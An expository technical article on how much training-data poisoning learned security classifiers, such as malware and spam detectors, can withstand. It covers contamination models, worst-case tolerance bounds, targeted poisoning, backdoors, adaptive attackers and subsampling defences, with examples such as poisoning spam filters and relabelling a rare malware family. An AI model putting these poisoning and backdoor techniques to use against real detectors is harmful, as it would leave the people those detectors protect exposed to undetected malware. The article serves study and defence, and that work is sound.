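# How much training-data poisoning a learned security classifier can withstand when attackers adapt

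## How security classifiers learn, and how their training data can be contaminated

A security classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and benign. It might separate malware from ordinary software, spam from wanted email, or misuse of an online service from normal use. Traditional antivirus software compared each file with a database of signatures, short byte sequences that analysts had found in known malware, so it caught only what the database already covered. A learned classifier derives its rule from a large collection of labelled examples, called the training set, and can flag files that no analyst has examined. Its security therefore depends on those examples, many of which are written by attackers.

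Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, were among the first to treat the training set as an attack surface, a part of a system through which an outsider can do damage. Using a network intrusion detector as their running example, they asked whether someone could mis-train it merely by sending it traffic. How much contaminated data such a detector can withstand depends partly on where the contamination enters.

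### One file, from collection to retraining

An Android app that secretly sends text messages to expensive numbers can influence a detector only after somebody collects it. New malware now appears too quickly for people to pick examples by hand. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025. Defenders instead gather examples from web repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that this lets outsiders add to the training database, though they usually cannot edit what is already there. The app's author decides how many variants circulate and when, and can hold some back so that the collection never contains them.

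The next step, feature extraction, turns the app into something a learning algorithm can process. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes this step in Drebin, an Android malware detector that inspects an app without running it. Drebin extracts strings such as the permission to send text messages, a call that reads the phone's device number, or a network address. Each string has its own position in a long vector, with a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if not.

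An outsider normally cannot change the extractor, but an app's author controls its input and can pad malicious code with material from harmless apps. Developers pick the list of strings, typically a few thousand, from the training data. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) found that, on a dataset of 224,965 apps from Google's store, a 10,000-string vocabulary retained a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. Contaminated examples could therefore, in principle, affect which features the detector has, as well as the weight it gives them.

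To label the app, defenders commonly send it to a service such as VirusTotal, which returns the verdicts of nearly 70 antivirus engines (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*). The engines often disagree, so defenders either trust one of them or count votes. Attackers write the files that the engines scan, so they can influence the labels without assigning them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) exploits this to poison training data. If defenders label files carefully by hand, attackers can contribute only clean-label examples, which are correctly labelled files of their choosing.

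In training, the algorithm looks for the rule that best fits the labelled vectors. Drebin uses a linear rule. It gives an app with vector $x$ the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per string and $b$ is a constant, and it reports malware when the score is zero or more. To find the weights, the algorithm minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)),$$

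where $y_i$ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app, and $C$ sets how much the examples count against a preference for small weights. An outsider's whole influence on this step runs through the terms of the sum. An example that already lies on the correct side by more than 1 contributes nothing, and deleting it would leave the weights unchanged. An example on the wrong side contributes more the further out it lies. A thousand redundant files may thus do no harm while a much smaller number of awkward ones shift the rule, and a bare count of contaminated examples cannot distinguish the two cases.

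Other learning methods are vulnerable to contaminated data at different points. In Trident, a language model drafts detection rules from logs of what malware does in a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts can run it safely. Saul and colleagues then discard any rule that matches even one of 7,006 benign files. Judging from this design rather than from an experiment, one malware file wrongly labeled "benign" would remove every rule it matched.

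Once the detector is in service, the app's author can try it out. Malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners, read the results and revise until nothing raises an alarm, according to earlier research that Saul and colleagues cite. This is one cause of concept drift, the change over time in the data that a classifier meets. In their tests on Windows files, a classifier that trained once on static features went from an F1 score of 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

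The standard remedy is active learning, in which the system selects new files, experts label them, and the classifier trains again. With monthly updates, the same kind of classifier caught 95.8% of malware, averaged over all months, compared with 93.6% without updates. The defender therefore has good reason to keep adding new files to the training data, which may include apps that evaded the detector the month before.

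### Poisoning, evasion and the ways a detector fails

Poisoning means changing a classifier's behaviour by adding, altering, relabelling or withholding training examples. Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained classifier misjudges it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage. Older papers call poisoning attacks "causative" and evasion attacks "exploratory".

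Spam illustrates the difference between evasion and poisoning because the attacker may use much the same words for both. In evasion, a spammer adds words typical of ordinary mail to an advertisement to try to get it past the filter. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a poisoning attack in which the spammer first sends harmless messages that share vocabulary with a planned campaign. If the filter retrains on these messages as wanted mail, it learns to associate their vocabulary with wanted mail, and the later advertisement passes unaltered. The attack fails if the filter retrains too late or if the advertisement depends on words that already mark it strongly as spam.

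A detector produces a false negative when it passes a harmful item as benign, and a false positive when it flags a benign item as harmful. Attackers can benefit from either error. A virus author wants false negatives, while an unscrupulous merchant might want a rival's detector to flag legitimate customers as intruders.

The tolerable false positive rate is also much lower than the tolerable miss rate, because benign items vastly outnumber harmful ones in most real traffic. When Saul and colleagues asked a language model to judge 1,000 sandbox reports directly, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign files, and they ruled it out for practical use because of those false positives. Their conventional static classifier had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

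Attackers can poison training data to degrade a classifier overall, so that it makes so many errors that its owners switch it off. Most of these errors may be false positives, since users soon abandon a filter that blocks wanted mail. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the verdict on chosen inputs while overall accuracy stays normal. A backdoor is a learned association that makes the classifier err whenever a chosen feature is present. Attackers plant the association during training and later add the feature to any file they want to get past the classifier. Backdoor attacks therefore require control over inputs both during training and when the classifier is in use, and Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that do.

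Accuracy on a held-out test set does not reliably reveal targeted poisoning or backdoors. The test set may contain neither the inputs the attacker targeted nor the feature that triggers the backdoor, in which case accuracy does not change.

### Why "tolerates 1%" is not yet a claim

The contamination rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, and reporting it requires specifying which examples make up the total. A detector's tolerance is the highest contamination rate at which a specified type of error stays below a set level.

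Suppose a training set of 100,000 files contains 10,000 malware files and 90,000 benign ones. If an attacker replaces 1,000 of the malware files, the contamination rate is 1% of the whole set and 10% of the malware class. If the attacker replaces 1,000 benign files instead, the rate is still 1% of the whole set, but only 1.1% of the benign class. A vendor could describe both cases as "1% contamination", although in the first the attacker controls a tenth of the malware examples the classifier learns from.

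How far the two rates diverge depends on how balanced the set is. BODMAS, a public benchmark of Windows files that Saul and colleagues used, originally held 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files. One per cent of it is about 1,344 files, which would make up 2.3% of the malware if all of them were malicious. If an attack concentrates on the malware class, a result from a nearly balanced benchmark like this one does not carry over to a set where malware is scarce. If the 1,000 replaced files were the only examples of one malware family, the attacker would control 1% of the set, 10% of the malware class and 100% of that family.

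The choice of error measure matters just as much. If contamination raises the detector's false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, 90,000 benign files will produce 900 false alarms instead of 90, which might make the product unusable. Yet accuracy over all 100,000 files would drop by only about 0.8 percentage points.

A thousand random labelling errors are a much milder problem than a thousand examples that an attacker chose after studying the data. Formal contamination models differ largely in how freely the attacker can choose those examples.

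In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. The paper specifies that the 1% is a share of the whole training set, that the attacker designs the messages, and that the damage is that the filter blocks wanted mail. It also presents focused attacks that keep a victim from receiving particular messages. The filter's general error rate, and any poisoning tolerance defined by it, are nearly irrelevant to those attacks.

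### The independence assumption, and three kinds of adaptive attacker

Much of the theory behind learned classifiers rests on the independence assumption, which holds that clean examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example is drawn from the same fixed distribution of possible files, and no example affects another. The usual guarantees also assume that the files the detector later classifies come from that distribution. Under those conditions, performance on a large enough sample is a fair guide to later performance.

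Malware data fits poorly with the assumption that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If a malware author releases 500 variants of one program, they are closer to one independent example than to 500. The distribution also drifts over time, even when nobody is trying to poison the data. When an author revises a file after each detection, the next example depends on the detector, which itself depends on earlier examples. Barreno and colleagues (2010) called learning when this assumption fails the crux of the secure learning problem.

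Researchers describe attackers who exploit these weaknesses as "adaptive", but they use the word for three different abilities.

A sample-adaptive attacker sees the drawn training sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious attacker must choose the contamination without seeing the sample. Biggio and colleagues assumed that their attacker had the training data. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case, and noted that a real attacker could collect a substitute sample from the same source. The assumption is sometimes plausible, for example when an attacker can eavesdrop on a network during the weeks in which a detector gathers its data.

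A detector-adaptive attacker observes the deployed detector over time and chooses the next examples in response. A malware developer with a public scanner can do this without access to the training set.

In the remaining usage, an "adaptive" attacker knows about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for attacks that take account of a system's protections, and Herzog and colleagues likewise consider an attacker adapted to their detector's architecture. Someone who has read the paper describing a defence may count as adaptive in this sense without having seen any training examples or verdicts. An experiment that gives the attacker one of these abilities is no evidence about the others, so "robust to adaptive attacks" needs to be spelled out, just as "tolerates 1%" does.

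The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues includes a model of a detector-adaptive attack that is simple enough to solve. The detector places a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and classifies everything inside as normal. At each retraining it admits only new points that it has classified as normal. The attacker wants one particular point outside the sphere to pass, and supplies acceptable points that pull the average towards it. Let $D$ be the distance that the centre has to move, measured in radii, and $T$ the number of retraining rounds. If the attacker supplies all the data, the number of points $M$ needed satisfies

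$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}.$$

The attacker needs at least 27 points to move the centre three radii in four rounds. The minimum falls to about 10 with ten rounds and approaches 7.4 as the number of rounds grows without limit. An attacker who takes more rounds therefore needs fewer points, and a single contamination rate cannot describe this tradeoff.

The numbers are tiny because this version contains no clean data. If $N$ clean points are present before the attack, the bound becomes $M \geq N(e^{D} - 1)$. Moving the centre by half a radius then takes at least 0.65 attack points for every clean one, or about 39% of the combined set. That is a high tolerance, but it applies to a toy detector that rejects every outlier and an attacker who wants to move the whole sphere.

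Barreno and colleagues expected learning algorithms to degrade differently as an attacker controls more of the training set, and suggested measuring the degradation so that designers could choose between algorithms. They were wary of testing each algorithm against a particular attack, because attackers would respond with attacks that the evaluation had left out.

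## What contamination models predict for a fixed training set

Theorists specify what an attacker may do to the training data and then bound the damage from any attack those rules allow, instead of testing particular attacks. The simplest results apply when the attacker contaminates the training set once, before training, and the clean examples satisfy the independence assumption.

### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

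Suppose a detector estimates the typical size of a normal file as the mean of $n$ samples. Changing one sample by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/n$, and nothing limits $\Delta$. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that a single altered sample can therefore make the error arbitrarily large.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest contamination rate at which an attacker can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, it is $1/n$, which is close to 0 in a large sample. For the median, it is 1/2, because the median stays within the range of the clean samples as long as they make up more than half of the data.

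An estimate can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. Suppose the clean values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds very large values until they make up a share $h$ of the data. The median then moves to the point with a share $1/(2(1-h))$ of the clean values below it. That is 0.013 standard deviations too high at 1% contamination, 0.14 at 10%, and 2.1 at 49%. If the attacker can also delete small clean values, the shift at 1% roughly doubles, to 0.025.

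Kamath gives a general bound. When the contaminated fraction $h$ is below one third, the median of $n$ samples lies within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n} + h$ of the true mean with 95% probability. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so it cannot remove the error from contamination.

### Four contamination models

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean labelled examples and $h$ the contamination rate, as a share of the whole training set.

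In Huber contamination, every example comes from the mixture $(1-h)D + hN$. The attacker is oblivious, meaning it picks the distribution $N$ before seeing the data, and it can only add examples.

In total-variation contamination, the attacker replaces $D$ with any distribution $D'$ that gives every event a probability within $h$ of its probability under $D$. In effect, the attacker replaces a share $h$ of the clean distribution with something else. The attacker still chooses $D'$ before anyone draws the sample.

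Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985. Each time the learning algorithm draws an example, the attacker has an independent probability $h$ of being allowed to replace it with any file and any label. The attacker knows the examples drawn so far but does not choose which ones can be replaced.

In nasty noise, which statisticians call strong contamination, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and replaces whichever share $h$ of it seems most useful. Some definitions fix the number of replacements, but *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary as if each example had an independent chance $h$ of being replaced. With 100,000 files and $h$ = 1%, the attacker replaces 1,000 files on average, with a standard deviation of about 30.

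Huber contamination is the weakest of the four models and nasty noise is the strongest. A malicious attacker who ignores the earlier examples and always draws from $N$ reproduces Huber contamination exactly. Total-variation contamination also includes Huber's model (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). Neither total-variation contamination nor malicious noise contains the other, since a total-variation attacker can remove chosen kinds of clean example and a malicious attacker can react to earlier examples. A nasty attacker has both abilities and also sees the whole sample, which may or may not help.

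The nasty noise model seems too pessimistic because outsiders usually cannot edit a malware database. But malware authors who withhold variants in effect remove examples, so total-variation contamination may describe the malware class better than Huber's model does.

### The cost in high dimensions

Detectors use thousands of features, so the high-dimensional version of the mean-estimation problem matters more. The standard test case is a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true means.

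Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can guarantee an error below order $h$, even under Huber contamination. Two Gaussians whose means are a distance of order $h$ apart overlap so heavily that an attacker can turn either one into the same mixture by adding roughly the probability mass that the other has and it lacks. Even an algorithm that learned this mixture perfectly from unlimited data could not determine which Gaussian was the original.

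That limit is harder to reach in many dimensions than in one. The obvious method, taking the median of each feature separately, leaves an error of order $h$ in every coordinate. Over $d$ coordinates, these errors can add up to $h\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 features and 1% contamination, that is one standard deviation instead of a hundredth of one. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same weakness.

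With Tukey's median, the error caused by contamination does not depend on dimension. The median is the point that is most central across all directions, and its total error is of order $\sqrt{d/n} + h$. Computing it is NP-hard, which makes it impractical beyond a few dimensions. Efficient filtering algorithms, first published in 2016, reach order $h\sqrt{\log(1/h)}$ plus the same sampling error. At 1% contamination, the extra factor $\sqrt{\log(1/h)}$ is only about 2.

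With 10,000 features, the sampling error term $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls to 0.01 only at 100 million examples. For a collection of 225,000 apps it is about 0.2, so, ignoring constants, sampling error would be much larger than the unavoidable error from 1% contamination.

All of these results assume that the clean data are Gaussian. If the data only have bounded variance, the best possible error rises to order $\sqrt{h}$, or 0.1 at 1% contamination. A cluster holding 1% of the data at a distance of 10 standard deviations shifts the mean by 0.1, and such a cluster could occur naturally in data with bounded variance. Robust estimation is impossible without any assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions whose mean can be identified only from one rare repeated value, which the attacker can delete. App features are zeros and ones, so the Gaussian figures are at best a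 rough guide to the size of the error.

### The Kearns–Li limit

For classifiers, the corresponding theory uses Valiant's model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Servedio (2025) reviews in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. An algorithm receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution, and the correct classifier is assumed to belong to a given class. Whatever the distribution, the algorithm must with high probability output a classifier whose error is below a target $\varepsilon$.

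Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved how much malicious noise any such algorithm can withstand. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof that needs only two possible files.

Call the files $u$ and $v$. File $u$ makes up a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the stream and $v$ makes up the remaining $\varepsilon$. Two classifiers in the class, A and B, both label $u$ as malware, but A labels $v$ as malware and B labels it as benign. One of them is right. Whenever the attacker gets to replace an example, the replacement is $v$ with the wrong label. The algorithm therefore receives

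- $u$, labelled malware, with probability $(1-h)(1-\varepsilon)$;
- $v$ with the right label, with probability $(1-h)\varepsilon$;
- $v$ with the wrong label, with probability $h$.

The attacker wants the last two probabilities to be equal:

$$(1-h)\varepsilon = h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At that rate, $v$ is labelled malware exactly as often as benign, whether A or B is right. The training data therefore have the same distribution either way, and no amount of data or computing power can distinguish the two cases. Whichever label the algorithm gives $v$, it is wrong in one of the cases, with an error of at least $\varepsilon$, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. An attacker with a higher rate can do the same by returning honest examples on the surplus turns.

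Nasty noise halves the limit. Suppose A and B differ on a share $2h$ of the stream. The nasty attacker flips the labels on half the examples of $v$, or a share $h$ of the training set. As before, $v$ then appears equally often with each label, but the unavoidable error is now $2h$. The malicious attacker does worse because most honest examples of $v$ survive, and it must add a false example to cancel each one.

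| Error must stay below | Malicious noise must stay below | Nasty noise must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0999% (about 100 files in 100,000) | 0.05% (50 files) |
| 1% | 0.99% (990 files) | 0.5% (500 files) |
| 5% | 4.76% (4,762 files) | 2.5% (2,500 files) |

For small target errors, then, the tolerable rate of malicious noise is almost equal to the target error. This is a problem for security products, which need very few false positives. In a set of 100,000 files, 90,000 of them benign, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to an error on 0.09% of all files. In the worst case, about 90 contaminated files could make that rate unachievable.

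These figures apply to classifiers that always give the same answer for the same file. A classifier that guessed at random on every $v$ would be wrong half the time in both cases, so its error would be $\varepsilon/2$ rather than as much as $\varepsilon$. If the algorithm may guess at random, the calculation gives a limit of $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which is the figure Servedio quotes. The tolerable rate is of order $\varepsilon$ with or without random guessing.

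In theory, an algorithm can come close to this limit. Blanc and colleagues note that searching the whole class for the classifier that agrees with the most training examples can keep the error to order $h$ under malicious or nasty noise. That search usually takes far too long to run.

Random labelling errors are a much smaller problem. If every label flips independently with probability $h$, a classifier with true error $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

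$$h + (1-2h)R.$$

This increases with $R$ for any $h$ below 1/2, so the best classifier still appears to be the best. The defender needs more data, by a factor of up to $1/(1-2h)^2$ in the bound that Diochnos proves, which is 25 at 40% noise. Diochnos also shows that, if a perfect classifier exists, letting an attacker choose which of the randomly exposed labels to flip does not increase the data needed. The Kearns–Li attacker does much more damage because they also choose the file, and can put all the contamination on $v$.

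### Why average error does not protect rare families

Suppose one malware family makes up 0.5% of the stream. A defender collects 100,000 examples, and the attacker controls 1% of them. The 99,000 clean examples include about 495 files from the family. The attacker's 1,000 examples look just like that family but are labeled "benign".

The false examples outnumber the true ones by two to one, so an algorithm that follows the majority will classify the whole family as benign. Its average error is only 0.5%, well within the roughly 1% that theory allows at this contamination rate, yet the detector misses every file in the family. If malware makes up a tenth of the stream, the detector now misses 5% of all malware, while its accuracy has dropped by half a percentage point.

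The attacker needed less than the full 1%. A family with a share $p$ of the clean stream loses its majority once the poisoned fraction $h$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$, the same expression as in the Kearns–Li limit. For this family, the threshold is just under 0.5%. For a family that makes up 0.01% of the stream, about ten poisoned files in 100,000 are enough.

The example assumes that the wrong labels enter the training set, which careful labelling by hand would prevent. But a guarantee about average error cannot rule out such an attack, because a detector can meet the guarantee while making all of its mistakes on one kind of input.

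### When the attacker has one file in mind

In theoretical models of targeted poisoning, the clean training sample and one target file are drawn independently from the same distribution. The attacker sees both, replaces up to a fraction $h$ of the sample, and wins if a classifier trained on the altered sample misclassifies the target. Error here means the probability that the attacker wins.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that learning remains possible if the attacker's share of the training set shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that if the attacker's share is fixed at $h$ and the class contains a perfect classifier, the best achievable error is of order $h \cdot d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible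 way.

Rare families show where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose 100 families each make up 0.01% of the stream, and the class of classifiers can give them any combination of labels. A training set of 100,000 files then has about ten from each family. An attacker who may replace ten files ($h$ = 0.01%) can corrupt the evidence about any one family, but not about two. If the attacker must pick the family blindly, the attack adds about 0.01% to the average error. A targeted attacker knows which family the target belongs to and uses all ten replacements on that family. This works for every one of the 100 families, which together make up 1% of the stream. The formula also gives 1%, since $h$ is 0.01% and $d$ is 100.

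To prove that an algorithm can do this well, Hanneke and colleagues split the sample into about $7hn$ blocks, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. The attacker's $hn$ files can affect at most a seventh of the blocks, so the attack can succeed only if at least 5/14 of the classifiers would misclassify the target even without the poisoning.

In the example, that means 70 blocks of about 1,430 files. If a classifier trained on $m$ clean files errs on roughly $d/m$ of the stream, each classifier errs on 7%. At least 5/14 of the classifiers can then be wrong on the same file for at most about 20% of files. The "1%" therefore leaves out a constant factor, which is about 20 in this rough calculation. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and they say that a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Their lower bound also stops at 1%, so it does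 not show that larger budgets force larger errors.

Voting also has a drawback. A family with 50 files in the training set would contribute fewer than one file per block on average, so most of the classifiers might be trained without any files from it.

Security data rarely allow a perfect classifier, because antivirus engines disagree about labels and a harmless app may contain the same strings as a malicious one. The natural measure is therefore excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best one in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable excess error is of order $\sqrt{h \cdot d}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the learning algorithm can make random choices. With $d$ = 100 and $h$ = 0.01%, $\sqrt{h \cdot d}$ is 10 percentage points.

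The argument starts from a biased coin. The algorithm is given $n$ tosses and must predict one more, while the attacker knows the outcome of that toss and can change a share $h$ of the data. If the probability of heads is $1/2 + \sqrt{h}$, the algorithm should nearly always predict heads, since otherwise it would lose about $\sqrt{h}$ in accuracy even with no attacker. At $1/2 - \sqrt{h}$, it should nearly always predict tails. Its probability of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's probability of heads increases by $2\sqrt{h}$. Somewhere in that range, changing a share $h$ of the data changes the prediction with probability of order $\sqrt{h}$.

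With $d$ coins, each accounts for about $1/d$ of the data. An attacker who uses the whole budget on the target coin controls a share $h \cdot d$ of its tosses, so $\sqrt{h}$ becomes $\sqrt{h \cdot d}$.

A deterministic algorithm must switch its prediction from tails to heads at some exact count. If clean samples tend to fall near that count, an attacker who can outweigh ordinary sampling fluctuation (about 0.3% of a sample of 100,000) can make the prediction wrong. Chornomaz and colleagues write that deterministic algorithms can be forced to an error close to 1.

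This is less serious than it sounds for most detectors, because the error approaches 1 when even the best classifier is wrong nearly half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove a lower bound for deterministic algorithms of roughly twice the best classifier's error. They also give a deterministic algorithm whose error is at most a constant times the best classifier's error, plus a term of order $h \cdot d$. If the best classifier errs on 1% of files, that upper bound could well be a better guarantee than 10 extra percentage points of error. The square-root rate matters most for files that the detector could barely judge even without poisoning.

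### What "worst case" means here

The Kearns–Li limit means that some stream of files exists on which no algorithm can succeed, but the stream a particular vendor receives may not be like that. Diochnos calls the two-file distribution in the proof "pathological". The attacker is also extreme, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the learning algorithm's state, as Shen (2021) explains in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*.

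The tolerance can be much higher when the classifiers in the class differ on more of the stream. The proof requires two classifiers that differ on a share $\varepsilon$ of the stream. If every rival to the right classifier instead differs from it on at least 10% of the stream, a malicious attacker needs a contamination rate of at least $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, before any rival fits the data equally well. Below that rate, an algorithm with enough data and computing time could identify the right classifier exactly.

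Shen's results for linear classifiers also show that the amount of poisoning a classifier can withstand depends on the distribution of the clean data. Without assumptions about that distribution, the general method he cites withstands malicious noise of order $\varepsilon/d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate and $d$ is the number of features. If the clean data come from a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian, efficient algorithms withstand order $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 features and a 1% target error, these rates are on the order of one example in a million and one in a hundred. Better algorithms may narrow this gap. Binary app features don't follow a log-concave distribution, so the second result doesn't cover them.

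The targeted bounds become uninformative for detectors of realistic size. A linear classifier with 10,000 features has a VC dimension $d$ of 10,001, so at $h$ = 0.01% the product $h \cdot d$ is already about 1, which is meaningless as an error rate. To bring the product down to 1%, $h$ would have to be about one example in a million, which is less than a single file in a collection of 225,000 apps. This does not mean that one poisoned file ruins every such detector, because the bound has to hold even for a stream containing thousands of small, unrelated groups of files. Real malware families share code and features that let a classifier learn about one family from another.

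However, collecting more data does not solve the problem in general. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learning algorithm, there is a single fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{h \cdot d}$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

Real attackers also have to produce files that run, and someone else usually assigns the labels, so the tolerance measured in experiments may be higher than the theory guarantees. It may also be higher because the experimenters did not think of the best attack, in which case it overstates the true tolerance.

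Measured tolerance can also be far lower than the limits suggest, because the limits describe the best possible algorithm, not the one a vendor uses. At 1% malicious noise, an ideal algorithm with enough data could keep its error to about 1% if a perfect classifier existed. At the same rate, the attack on SpamBayes made the filter useless just by adding messages, without replacing any.

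## Whether seeing the training sample makes the attacker stronger

A nasty attacker sees the whole training set before corrupting it, while a Huber attacker must commit to a plan in advance. If seeing the data made a large difference, a vendor could protect a detector by keeping its training files secret, and theorems about attackers who can't see the data would be of little use for a detector that learns from public data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether a defender can always cancel the advantage of seeing the data.

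### The same budget, with and without the data

To isolate the effect of seeing the data, the comparison allows both attackers the same kinds of change, such as adding, removing or relabelling examples, up to the same contamination rate. The oblivious attacker changes the distribution the sample is drawn from, and the sample-adaptive attacker changes the drawn sample. The sample-adaptive attacker is at least as strong because they can ignore what they see. The question is whether every algorithm that withstands oblivious attackers has a counterpart that does about equally well against sample-adaptive ones.

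The counterpart sometimes has to be a different algorithm. Suppose the data are a million fair coin tosses, and an algorithm raises an alarm if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker can hardly change that rate, because biasing the coin does not control the last two digits of the count. A sample-adaptive attacker counts the heads and can set off the alarm every time by changing at most 50 tosses.

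Most learning algorithms are less fragile. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022 that statistical query algorithms need no change. These algorithms use the data only through averages of bounded functions, such as the share of examples that are malware and contain a particular string. As far as they knew, every algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise could be written this way.

The proof starts with an algorithm that uses a single average. Let $T$ be the highest value to which an oblivious attacker can push that average. Suppose a sample-adaptive attacker pushes it as high as the budget allows on every possible sample. Pooling these corrupted samples gives a distribution that an oblivious attacker could have chosen, so the sample-adaptive attacker's result is at most $T$ on average. The result varies little between samples because changing one clean example among $n$ moves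 it by an amount of order $1/n$. The sample-adaptive attacker therefore almost never gets far above $T$. A geometric argument reduces algorithms that use many averages to this case.

### Training on a random subsample

For all other algorithms, the 2022 paper proposed a remedy. If an algorithm needs $n$ examples, the defender collects a much larger number, $m$, and trains on $n$ of them picked at random. The attacker may corrupt the whole collection before the random selection. In the coin example, the attacker can fix the number of heads in the full collection but not in a random tenth of it.

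In 2022, Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works against attackers who only add examples. Deng and colleagues had earlier found that a standard method for selecting features often failed against a sample-adaptive attacker but succeeded against an oblivious one. Blanc and colleagues showed that with subsampling, the method would succeed against both. The general case remained a conjecture until *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026; first circulated in 2024) proved it for every type of corruption.

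Subsampling leaves the poisoning rate roughly unchanged, and the attacker's budget is a rate, so an attacker with 1% of the collection still has about 1% of the subsample. But the attacker can no longer coordinate the poisoned examples with the particular clean examples that end up in the subsample with them.

Blanc and Valiant illustrate the argument with another fair coin. The attacker may change half of the tosses, so they change every toss that landed on the less common side. The collection is then all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2, so a random subsample of two tosses is always two heads or two tails. No oblivious attacker can produce that pattern, because independent tosses of a coin that can land on either side will sometimes differ.

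However, an attacker could produce it by choosing at random between two oblivious plans, "always heads" and "always tails". Each plan is within the budget, and picking between them at random succeeds, on average, no more often than the better plan does alone. The sample-adaptive attacker in this example is therefore no stronger than the best oblivious one.

The general proof shows that, after subsampling, every sample-adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious plans. The plans come from imagining that $r$ random examples from the corrupted collection are revealed. Given their contents, small groups of the remaining examples are almost independent. Each possible set of contents defines one plan.

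The choice of $r$ involves a compromise. If $r$ is too small, the remaining examples still depend on each other. If it is too large, each plan describes such a specific collection that an oblivious attacker could not have afforded it. Let $k$ be the number of values the attacker can give each example, including its original value. Up to constants, the two errors are

$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{r}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\sqrt{\frac{r \ln k}{m}}.$$

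To bring the first down to a permitted discrepancy $e$, $r$ must be of order $n^2 \ln k / e^2$. Substituting this into the second gives the size of the collection:

$$m \text{ of order } \frac{n^4 (\ln k)^2}{e^4}.$$

The discrepancy $e$ is a difference in probability. If oblivious attackers can make the original algorithm fail at most 5% of the time and $e$ = 0.1, then sample-adaptive attackers can make the subsampled version fail at most 15% of the time.

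### What the guarantee costs

For an algorithm that trains on $n$ = 1,000 examples, with $e$ = 0.1, the formula gives $10^{12}/10^{-4} = 10^{16}$ examples before the logarithm and the unstated constant are included. Microsoft reported 4.5 million new malware files a day for 2025, and at that rate collecting $10^{16}$ examples would take about six million years.

The logarithm matters little if the attacker can only remove examples or flip a label between "malware" and "benign", because $k$ is then 2 and $(\ln k)^2$ is about 0.5. If the attacker can replace an example with any combination of 10,000 binary features and a label, $\ln k$ is about 6,900, and the requirement rises to roughly $5 \times 10^{23}$.

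If we ignore the logarithm and the constant, Blanc and Valiant's theorem would cover a subsample of only two apps from a collection of 225,000. They suggest that practitioners who are unsure which contamination model applies should try subsampling anyway. It may well help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for datasets of realistic size, and a detector trained on fewer files is usually less accurate.

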